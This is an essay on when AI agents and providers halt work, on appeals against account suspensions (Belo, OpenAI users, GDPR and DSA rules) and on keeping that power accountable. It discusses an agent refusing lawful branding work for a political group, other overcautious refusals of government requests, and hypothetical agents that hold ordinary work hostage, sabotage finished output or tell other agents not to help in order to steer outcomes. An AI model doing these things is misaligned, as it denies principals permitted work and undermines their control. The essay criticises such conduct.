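*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a competing proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their principals. They base it on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent must still obey the law, partly so that the principal can't profit by shifting harm onto outsiders. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise concludes that an agent should be loyal to its principal except where an action would break the law.

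This is the better general rule for delegated work, but it needs a way to deal with doubtful cases. Legal systems often excuse a minor offence that prevents a much greater harm, so the U-turn may not be a crime. A system can also be wrong about the law. A reviewer with legal knowledge should be able to find that an action is lawful and lift the halt. That is different from agreeing that the action is illegal and allowing it because somebody has promised to pay.

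Slavkovik and colleagues' table lets users override refusals that protect the users' own safety, yet in discussing their examples they write that a blind person should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the user understands the danger. The blind owner may not know about the car, while a climber who has read the weather warning can choose to go anyway.

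In another of their examples, a surgeon wants a medical robot to attempt a risky operation it has refused. They discuss this as a danger to the user, but the patient bears the risk, so the surgeon's acceptance is not enough. Similarly, the passenger in a robot taxi usually doesn't own the car, and can't consent to damage on the owner's behalf.

A more workable test is therefore who would bear the harm. Users can override a halt if they or their organisation would bear it, they have the authority to accept it, and they know what they are accepting. If others would bear the harm, someone who can take their interests into account should decide.

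Current products make a simpler distinction. Claude Code has "soft" rules, which a specific instruction from the user can override, and "hard" rules, which it can't. The built-in hard rule forbids sending private data outside. But Anthropic points out that the user can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves. To stop the agent from running a command in any mode, an organisation has to set a separate rule.

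### How far an override should reach

A reviewer who lifts one halt has normally examined only one action, so if the override covers more, later actions run without review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

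An override should specify the action, the target, the amount or other limits, and an expiry time. Just before the action runs, the system should check it against these terms and ask again if anything has changed. Claude Code applies a similar principle to the user's instructions. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but a direct instruction to do that on a particular branch does.

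Repeated overrides don't prove that people want a permanent exception. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a team has lifted the same kind of halt twenty times, someone with authority over the rule should review those cases and decide whether to change it, so that the next person to click "approve" doesn't change it by accident.

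Salerno and colleagues also recommend separating the rejection of one action from that of a whole approach. If a manager stops an agent from emailing a customer list, the manager needs to tell it whether the wording was wrong or whether nobody should email those customers. In the first case the agent can rewrite the message, but in the second, texting the customers instead would circumvent the manager's decision.

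### The end of the invoice case

When the agent paused the payment, it locked invoice 2217 so that nobody could pay it by another route, and passed the record to the accounts team. A second AI model could have checked for a call note misfiled under another supplier, but it would have had the same documents as the agent. None of them could prove who sent Wednesday's email, so the review needed a person who could check by phone.

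The clerk's call at 11:05 satisfied payment rule 6, so nobody had to set the rule aside. The system checked that the amount and the account had not changed, then released the payment. If the supplier changes its bank details again, somebody will have to call again.

If the supplier had not answered by 14:00, the case would have gone to the finance manager. Paying without confirmation and waiting until Monday have similar expected costs once she includes the supplier's borrowing, so she might reasonably choose either, depending on how well the firm could absorb a €40,000 loss. If she decided to pay, the record would have to include her name and reason, and the override would cover only this payment. If she didn't answer by 15:00, the payment would stay on hold, as stated in the first notice.

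As it turned out, the accounts team, the finance manager and the supplier all received the same short message:

> The supplier has confirmed its new bank details by phone. The €40,000 payment for invoice 2217 went out at 11:10 today. Please do not pay this invoice again.

The agent received the status "paid" and removed the invoice from its list. The halt lasted just under two hours and cost the firm €50 for a phone call.

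## Appeals against suspensions and other lasting restrictions

Halting the invoice delayed one payment by two hours. If the AI provider had instead suspended the firm's whole account that morning, the other 11 suppliers would have gone unpaid too.

Suspensions, bans and other lasting restrictions affect everyone who uses the account, most of whom had nothing to do with the suspected breach. They can cut off access to conversation histories, saved instructions and unfinished work. The provider usually writes the rule, gathers the evidence, makes the decision and hears the appeal.

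OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that after a bannable offence the company may close the same person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Someone banned by mistake therefore can't rely on starting again with a new email address, and has to win the appeal.

### The Belo case

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic shut down more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, complained that staff had lost their integrations, skills (saved instructions for particular tasks) and conversation histories without warning.

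In its email, Anthropic referred to "a high volume of signals associated with your account" that broke its Usage Policy. It did not identify the rule, describe the signals or say which accounts they came from. It told Belo that its team had reviewed the signals "to validate our system's findings". To appeal, Belo had to fill in a Google Form.

Molina posted the email on X, where it spread widely. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo got its access back after 15 hours, and that outsiders could not tell whether this was because of a review or the bad publicity. Molina wrote that the suspension was "apparently" a false positive. Neither report quotes an explanation from Anthropic.

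If Molina is right, the claim of prior human review is troubling. Either a person looked at the evidence and made the same mistake as the software, or the check was too superficial to catch it. Alternatively, one employee may have broken a rule, and Anthropic may have decided to overlook it. Even then, Anthropic could have restricted only that employee's account.

Belo may not be the only such case. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme describes about 70 people at an agricultural technology company losing access on the same Monday. Each person received an individually addressed email, so alpinisme first tried to remember having done something wrong. This is one employee's account, but the notice should make clear whether the provider has restricted a person or their organisation, which would easily prevent this confusion.

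Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* describes a screen that lists each organisation on hold, with a button to request a review. Anthropic gives no deadline for the review and warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

### Complaints about OpenAI

OpenAI faced similar complaints in October and November 2026. A security researcher who posts as log4j reported that OpenAI disabled their account on 23 October, about two days after they described taking full control of their own Samsung television. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), the email about the ban contained only a label, "Cyber Abuse", and an appeal button. log4j says that they lost about $500, and that they only took software apart on their own computer and never looked for weaknesses to exploit. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* noted that OpenAI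 had not confirmed by 28 October which activity it had flagged, so the ban may have been unrelated to the television.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that people should not lose their accounts simply for reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works). He called the blocks largely accidental and promised a fix. He replied on 26 October, two weeks after the first reports of such bans, according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*. His reply makes a mistake in log4j's case more likely but doesn't prove there was one.

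Other users complained about how their appeals were handled. In *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения*, a Russian news article, a subscriber of about four years claims that OpenAI rejected one appeal within a few minutes and another in about a minute. A developer in *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?* reports a rejection within seconds, while the user in *API Appeal stuck in escalation for 2.5 months* was still waiting for a decision. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter who had been pasting security specialists' CVs into ChatGPT received a standard reply that ruled out further appeals.

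A reviewer might reject an obvious spammer's appeal in a minute, so a fast rejection doesn't prove that no person was involved. But nobody could read an account's history and the user's explanation in a few seconds.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported on its status page that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella reported receiving a ban email on 5 June and asked for help. OpenAI's support staff confirmed the known issue, but later replied that the responsible team had reviewed the account and upheld the ban, and that they could give no further information. rvarella could not tell whether the team had checked for this issue.

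The evidence for these claims varies:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts in June 2026 | OpenAI |
| Blocks on reverse engineering were largely accidental | An OpenAI engineer |
| log4j did nothing that broke the rules | log4j alone |
| OpenAI rejected appeals within minutes or seconds | Users alone |
| One appeal went unanswered for two and a half months | One user alone |

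OpenAI sends a fuller notice when it temporarily suspends an account because ChatGPT detected a request for child sexual abuse material. Business Today reports that the email gives the reason, the length of the suspension and a link to appeal. The account stays suspended during an appeal, but the user can sign in again when the suspension period ends, unless another restriction applies. These measures cover personal accounts on the web and mobile apps but not Codex or business workspaces, so they would not have covered log4j's work in Codex or a company in Belo's position.

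OpenAI's general promises are weaker. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states that OpenAI "may" notify users with details and reasons, and "may reassess" a decision after an appeal. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI will reverse the decision. On its help page about deactivated accounts, OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline.

### How often appeals succeed at Anthropic

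Anthropic has published its numbers of bans, appeals and successful appeals since 2025. Anthropic (2025) gives the figures for late 2024, and Anthropic (2026) those for the first half of 2026. The last column is calculated from the rounded totals:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
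| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals stayed near 3% in Anthropic's updates of August 2025 and January 2026, then more than tripled while bans rose almost eightfold. Perhaps the detection systems became less accurate, the reviewers became more generous, or Anthropic started banning a different type of account. The totals don't show which explanation is right, because they don't separate spammers from people in unsupported countries or from paying businesses. Some of the appeals also probably concern bans from the previous period.

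In the latest period, Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day. That is 0.37% of all bans, but users appealed only about one ban in 29.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI files separate data on complaints in the European Union.

### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 12, the company must normally respond within a month.

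Many AI bans fall outside these rules. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company like Belo could not use Article 22 even if it were based in Europe. Losing an account used for recipes would hardly count as a serious effect, but a freelance translator who lost her main tool and her clients' files would have a better argument.

The right also does not apply if a person really made the decision, but a token check is not enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had made automated decisions when it closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, because Uber had not shown that its staff's review was much more than symbolic. If a European user received a notice like Belo's, the provider would need a record of what the person examined, not just the notice's sentence about human validation.

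In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision counts as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Companies may now make these automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Somebody banned from an AI service in the UK therefore has much the same right to challenge the ban as somebody in the EU, but the provider has more freedom to automate the decision.

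### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA, which also requires statements of reasons, suit account bans better because they protect businesses as well as individuals and apply even when a person made the decision. Under Article 20, an online platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it removes content or suspends an account. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform can't decide complaints by software alone.

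Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, a user can take a dispute with a platform to an independent settlement body that a national regulator has certified. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* lists account suspensions, removed posts and lost advertising income among the decisions these bodies can examine. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to accept the result.

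Both articles apply to services that store and publish material for their users, and it is unclear how much of an AI assistant fits that description. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the developer forum, the Sora video tool and GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT that users can share). OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not specify which. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the DSA.

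A user whose public GPT OpenAI removes from its catalogue can probably rely on both articles. The articles are a poor fit for a programmer who loses access to a private coding agent, because the agent doesn't publish anything.

ChatGPT's new legal status does not close this gap. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT must meet extra duties by January 2027, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights. But Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, and the new designation doesn't trigger them. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was already subject to the general rules for both platforms and search engines.

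OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people do not experience ChatGPT through search, and that the Commission may or may not designate the chat function later. They also argue that OpenAI may have to include the chat function in its risk assessment as a "related system". Such an assessment could reveal a pattern of bad bans, but it would not give individual users a way to appeal them.

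### What independent reviewers have found

The best figures on independent review come from social media. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre is one of the settlement bodies certified under Article 21, and it handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, so somebody banned from ChatGPT or Claude can't appeal to it.

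| Type of decision | Cases with the content reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All cases | 2,907 | 59% |

The figure for suspensions is the most relevant to AI bans and the least certain. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval runs from about 27% to 43%. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because the reviewers could examine only those for which a platform supplied the content. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions. About 4,600 of these concerned Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the content for fewer than 100 of them.

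If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default. It did this 7,378 times. Counting these cases, users succeeded 88% of the time, but in most of them nobody had examined whether the platform was right. A default decision also doesn't reopen the account, since the platform can ignore it. On average, users waited 65 days for a decision.

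Platforms also reverse many of their own decisions. According to the European Commission, they have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally since the DSA took effect. In *DSA appeals*, Maynard calculated a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, among the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, granted 3,488 user appeals in the same period, 42% of the total.

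Anthropic's 10.6% is lower than these rates, but that doesn't mean its bans are more accurate or its reviewers harsher. All of Anthropic's cases concern banned accounts, many of which may be fake, whereas most of the platforms' cases probably concern posts.

Appeals Centre Europe asks platforms only for the last piece of content that led to a suspension, but it usually doesn't receive even that and has to decide by default. A ban from an AI service could be based on much more, such as a month of private conversations, code and payment details. Unless the provider assembles that evidence when it imposes the ban, an outside reviewer will have nothing to judge.

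### Four designs for an appeal

Legal scholars have compared appeal systems by asking whether the law sets exact steps or only a general standard, and whether it guarantees just a procedure or also a right to a certain result. Existing laws provide an example of each combination:

| | Procedure only | Procedure and a right to a result |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | GDPR, Article 22: the person may contest the decision, but the article has no test for who should win | The EU's "right to be forgotten": a search engine must remove certain outdated or irrelevant results about a person, after weighing the public interest |
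| Exact steps | U.S. copyright takedowns: after the user objects, the host restores the material in 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues | U.S. credit card disputes: the card company must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, resolve it within 90 and correct any billing error |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's general appeals most resemble Article 22. A user can object, but doesn't know how long an answer will take or what evidence would be enough. The copyright procedure has fixed deadlines, but an honest user may be too afraid of a lawsuit to object.

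The credit card rules are the best model for a suspended account. The customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the company investigates, and is entitled to a correction if the bill was wrong. An AI provider can't copy these rules completely, because a card company risks only the disputed sum, while a provider that reopens a hacker's account puts other people's computers at risk. Whether a user gets access during the appeal therefore has to depend on how dangerous that access would be.

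### Verified access

Some work is legitimate for one person and criminal for another, so a provider can check who users are and what they do before a classifier assesses their requests. CafeF describes two OpenAI programmes that do this. Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February, lets verified defenders analyse malware or reverse-engineer software with fewer refusals. Daybreak is for vetted security teams, and its higher tier includes a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's own tests, that model completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol.

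A reviewer could use verification to settle an appeal. Suppose a provider has banned a researcher who may be testing her own equipment. The reviewer could restore her ordinary access immediately and keep the security features blocked until she proves that she owns the equipment. She could continue her other work, and the provider would not have to rely on her word before allowing the riskier security work.

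OpenAI doesn't guarantee applicants a place in Daybreak, so people it turns down also need a way to appeal. Verification can be hard for independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them, and some will not want to hand over identity documents. The provider should accept other evidence, such as a receipt and a photo of the serial number to show that someone owns a television.

Identity verification also can't replace a clear rule. The day after log4j's ban, another user asked OpenAI whether standard access lets people take control of their own devices or whether they need Daybreak. If standard access is enough, making them prove their identity serves no purpose.

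Legitimate researchers may leave a provider if its restrictions are unpredictable. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models. He had used GLM 5.3, a model that people can download and run themselves, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. If honest security researchers move to such models, the provider loses their business and their reports of false positives.

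### A procedure with deadlines

The deadlines below are suggestions for a suspension that threatens somebody's livelihood or stops an organisation's work:

| Deadline | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| When the suspension starts | Tells the owner and administrators which rule, accounts and conduct are involved, how long the suspension lasts and how to appeal. Keeps all data. |
| Within 1 hour | Lets people read and export their work, except for flagged material |
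| Within 4 hours | Has a person check whether a narrower restriction would be enough, even if nobody has appealed |
| 1 working day after an appeal | Has a new reviewer decide what access to allow during the appeal |
| 5 working days after an appeal | Has the same reviewer confirm, change or lift the suspension, with written reasons |
| After a rejection | Gives the user 30 days to go to an outside body, and keeps the data until that body decides |

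The four-hour check is for cases like Belo's. The first answer to an appeal filed on Friday would not have been due until Monday, and by then the firm would have lost its weekend and most of a working day. A quick check might have found that the signals came from one or two accounts.

The reviewer must not have made or approved the original decision, and should report to a different manager from whoever did. OpenAI writes that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". A reviewer who sets out to confirm a ban is unlikely to notice that it was wrong, though OpenAI's wording may just be loose.

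Access during the appeal should fit the suspected harm. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, the owner may still be able to use the GPT privately during the review, but can't edit or share it. This is sensible because private use does little damage if the suspected problem is what other people might see.

Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, although it may limit what they can export, depending on the violation. An export can save years of conversations, but it doesn't keep an agent running. The housing charity with the expired registration documents would still need to find beds that night. The provider could let the charity's booking agent continue with a short list of approved actions while someone checks the documents.

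If the provider has good evidence of an attack in progress, it should close the account completely. Even read-only access might help a thief who has taken over somebody else's account, so the export should then wait until the real owner proves their identity. A reviewer should examine these cases the same day, because a mistake would leave the user with no access to their account.

A missed deadline should have consequences. The simplest consequence is to restore ordinary access unless a senior manager records a specific danger and renews that finding each week. Unlike the default decisions about social media, this would give the user practical help.

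The number of appeals would make human review expensive, but still feasible for a large AI company. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months. If each took 15 minutes and a reviewer handled 24 a day, Anthropic would need about 130 full-time reviewers. Many appeals from fake accounts would take less time. Software could also approve clear cases, such as accounts caught by a known fault, while a person checks every proposed rejection. The provider would have to check a sample of the automatic approvals, since spammers will learn to write appeals that succeed.

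A successful appeal should also undo the ban's other effects. The provider should reconnect integrations, refund the lost days and remove the violation from the account's history. Appeals Centre Europe recommended a similar correction for a Romanian user whom TikTok had suspended over a post it labelled hate speech. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and asked TikTok to restore it and delete the strike against the account. TikTok did both. If the mistaken strike had stayed, it could have counted against the user the next time a filter flagged one of their posts.

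## Keeping the power to halt accountable

A successful appeal restores one account but seldom changes the rule or classifier behind the ban, so the same mistake can happen to someone else.

### How small halts add up

An error in a classifier affects every firm that uses it at the same time, whereas a bank clerk who misreads a rule affects only the customers at one desk. Suppose a provider updates a classifier, and the new version wrongly stops three tasks a week at each of 20,000 firms. If each mistake wastes 20 minutes, the firms together lose 20,000 hours a week. Each firm loses only an hour, so hardly anyone complains, and those who do can't tell that the other firms have the same problem.

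Dissatisfied customers can in principle switch suppliers, but a firm that has built its instructions, integrations and tests around one model has to redo much of that work. In March 2026, even the US defence department, which had several other AI suppliers, gave its units 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

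*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that companies in this position already govern, because they decide what people may say, find and do, though they lack the public authority that a government would need. It separates whether a system works well from whether people accept the provider's right to set the rules, which providers tend to confuse. People could still reject that right even if the provider's classifier were very accurate. The argument is strongest where customers have few alternatives, since a small provider with twenty rivals has a better claim to choose its own customers.

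### The rule against helping competitors

The "frontier_llm" refusal category, which replaced Fable 5's hidden limits, protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Anthropic writes the rule, runs the classifier and measures the errors, and some of the people it blocks are employed by its rivals.

Anthropic also bills customers for these refusals at the normal rate of the model that ran the request, even when the model has written nothing. If a fallback model then answers, the customer pays for that as well. Refusals in two other categories are billed the same way, while a "cyber" refusal is free unless the model had already begun answering.

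Anthropic's stated purpose is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Having to pay for every attempt is a sensible deterrent to an attacker who tries a million versions of a forbidden prompt. The low volume of false positives in these categories is less reassuring, because the error rate could still be very high. If a category stops only 200 requests a day, 100 false positives would mean that half its refusals are wrong.

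The charges are probably small for most customers. The incentive is more worrying, because an overly strict rule earns the provider a little money and slows its competitors. That does not show that Anthropic abuses the rule, and a company has no general duty to help its rivals, especially when it openly says in its commercial terms that it won't. But the incentive makes Anthropic's own assurance less reliable here than in the other categories.

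Somebody outside the company should hear appeals in this category. The provider should refund every refusal that a reviewer overturns, which would also give customers a reason to report mistakes. It should also publish the percentage of errors in each category it bills, along with the number of cases.

### Declining to take part, or steering the result

An AI system that people depend on can influence them by stopping work. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline to take part in something it objects to, but its aim should be to stay out of it, not to steer what happens next.

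Suppose an agent arranges the nurses' shifts at a hospital that plans to close a ward. If the agent declines to write a press release that it has good reason to think is false, it is choosing not to take part. But if it stops arranging shifts until the hospital abandons the closure, it is using the hospital's dependence on it to make policy.

A good statement of reasons has to include what would change the outcome, which can look like bargaining. A condition is acceptable if meeting it would fix a problem with the halted step. For example, an AI can hold a payment until somebody confirms the bank details. It should not hold the payroll until the company changes its supplier, because there is nothing wrong with the payroll.

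An agent could also steer the result less openly, by leaving the work unusable by anyone else or by telling other agents not to help. Designers can guard against this by limiting a halt to the disputed step and making the agent hand over the work it has finished, along with the record. If the agent considers the step too dangerous for anyone to take, it can tell the reviewer, who then decides.

The distinction between declining a task and stopping it becomes less useful at a large scale. If one model does most of the work in an industry and every copy declines the same task, the task may rarely get done, even though no copy stopped anyone else from doing it. Customers need alternatives, and someone besides the provider needs a say in which tasks the model declines, because better instructions to the model would not solve this.

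### Refusals that depend on who is asking

In Blaze Media, Donald Kendal described such a refusal at the Heartland Institute, an American group where he is a director. A colleague was using Claude to design a website about climate conferences and asked for ideas to make the institute's branding more prominent. Claude declined, citing the institute's record of disputing the scientific consensus on climate change. It said the "downstream effect" would be "making climate misinformation more polished and persuasive", and offered to help if it had misread the situation.

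Kendal objects that the request was lawful and did not require Claude to make up facts. He compares the refusal to an electricity company cutting off a newspaper whose editorials it dislikes. He accepts that AI systems should refuse to help with fraud or violence, but thinks branding a lawful website is different.

The article gives only one side's account. It reproduces Claude's reply but not the rest of the conversation, and has no response from Anthropic. One refusal also can't show how often Claude refuses requests like this, or whether it would have agreed on a second attempt. But Claude gave a specific reason, so Kendal could dispute it. If Claude had said only that it couldn't help, his colleague might have blamed a technical fault.

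Better presentation can help a misleading message reach more people, which is the case for the refusal. But a logo makes no claim about the climate, and most political groups believe their opponents mislead the public. A human designer may turn the institute away, and it will hire another, but a popular model that applies the same judgement in every conversation has a much larger effect. A more defensible policy would be to refuse to write particular false statements, whoever asks for them, and to help with the rest.

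A provider can test for this problem with paired requests, much like the replay test for the invoice. An auditor writes one request for branding ideas and runs it 20 times for each of several organisations, changing only the name. The organisations should include some that play down climate risks and some that exaggerate them. If the model refuses 18 times out of 20 for one kind of group and once for the other, the name is affecting its decisions, and the provider has to point to a published rule that justifies the difference or correct it. The auditor should choose the organisations, because the provider might pick names it knows won't reveal a difference.

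### Who decides for a public body

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

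On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes it from sensitive defence contracts. He also told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

The department's argument is about who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute backed the government in court. Its statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it doesn't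 intend sabotage.

The department also denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that is right, the two sides were arguing about who had the final say, not about anything the department planned to do.

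Anthropic's argument is partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The limits were also purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the department was running it. It therefore could not halt an operation partway through.

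A model can still refuse on its own because of how its developer trained it. PJ Media's commentary on the case, *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), reports that Claude had declined some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. In 2025 it also refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A public body that uses a model built for general use should expect similar problems and test the model on its own work before relying on it.

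Two federal courts reached different results about the designation, under different laws. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) and PJ Media describe the second ruling:

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
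| Source of the risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" able to disrupt or manipulate a system |
| Anthropic's motives | No evidence that it would sabotage its model | Irrelevant, and the judges did not doubt its "noble intentions" |
| Retaliation for criticism | Yes | No, the exclusion followed a refusal of contract terms |

Judge Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing necessary work. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. On that reading, almost any built-in safeguard could count as a supply chain risk if the government disliked it.

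On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

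The designation was itself a halt, and the California court judged it by the test from *Mathews*. It held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first. The department's four-page risk assessment relied mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic could easily have corrected this, but it learned of the reasoning only after it had sued, and by the time of the ruling the government no longer defended the claim. (Anthropic was asking for much the same things that Belo had lacked when Anthropic suspended its accounts.)

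The department also seems to have decided before writing down its reasons. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials call it "the hallmark of pretext" that the formal determination came four days after the public announcement.

Both sides have a point about control, and which one is right depends partly on when the limit is set. A supplier should be free to say in advance, and in writing, that it won't sell a tool for a certain use, since the public body can then buy another. Once the tool is in service, a public official should decide whether to lift a halt. If an officer really did have to phone the supplier for permission during an operation, the supplier would be reviewing a government decision without having been appointed to do so.

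A contract is also a poor way to protect citizens from surveillance. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, so the protection might disappear when the department changed supplier. A law passed by the legislature would bind the department whichever model it used.

### Planning for a supplier that stops

The order of 27 February affected public bodies differently. The defence department had about six months to replace Claude. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal staff, blocked Claude at once. The Department of Health and Human Services did not ask its employees to work out what depended on Claude until after the order to stop.

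An organisation should list in advance the tasks that can't wait and, for each one, who would do the work, and with what, if the AI system stopped tonight. It should also keep copies of its instructions and records outside the provider's account. A second model from the same provider helps with a single refusal but not with a suspension, and a second provider may have a similar rule. Staff should therefore try the backup on real work a few times a year, so that a pharmacy, for example, doesn't discover its faults while patients are waiting.

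The contract should also require the supplier to give notice of rule changes and to keep undisputed work running for a fixed period after a disagreement. Amodei's offer to help with the move is a good model for this clause. The supplier would still need the right to stop immediately if someone were using the account to attack others.

### Separating the roles

One company can write a rule, apply it, decide appeals and report on how well the process works, but different people should do each job. The person who wrote a rule tends to read it as she meant it, but the user had only the wording to go by. A security team rewarded for blocking attacks has little reason to admit that it blocked a customer by mistake.

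The appeals staff need a separate manager, their own budget and the power to send a faulty rule back to the people who wrote it. For example, if the staff overturn three similar halts in a month, the rule's writers could have 30 days to change it or explain in writing why they won't. A company with five employees can't divide the work like this, but it can pay an outside reviewer for the few cases that matter most.

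People also need to know when a rule changes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends rulebooks in plain language, a log of each version, advance notice of important changes and a short explanation of the reasons. An entry might read:

> From 18 May, the biology filter will also cover questions about growing viruses. We expect it to stop some university laboratory work that it now allows. Laboratories can apply for verified access before that date.

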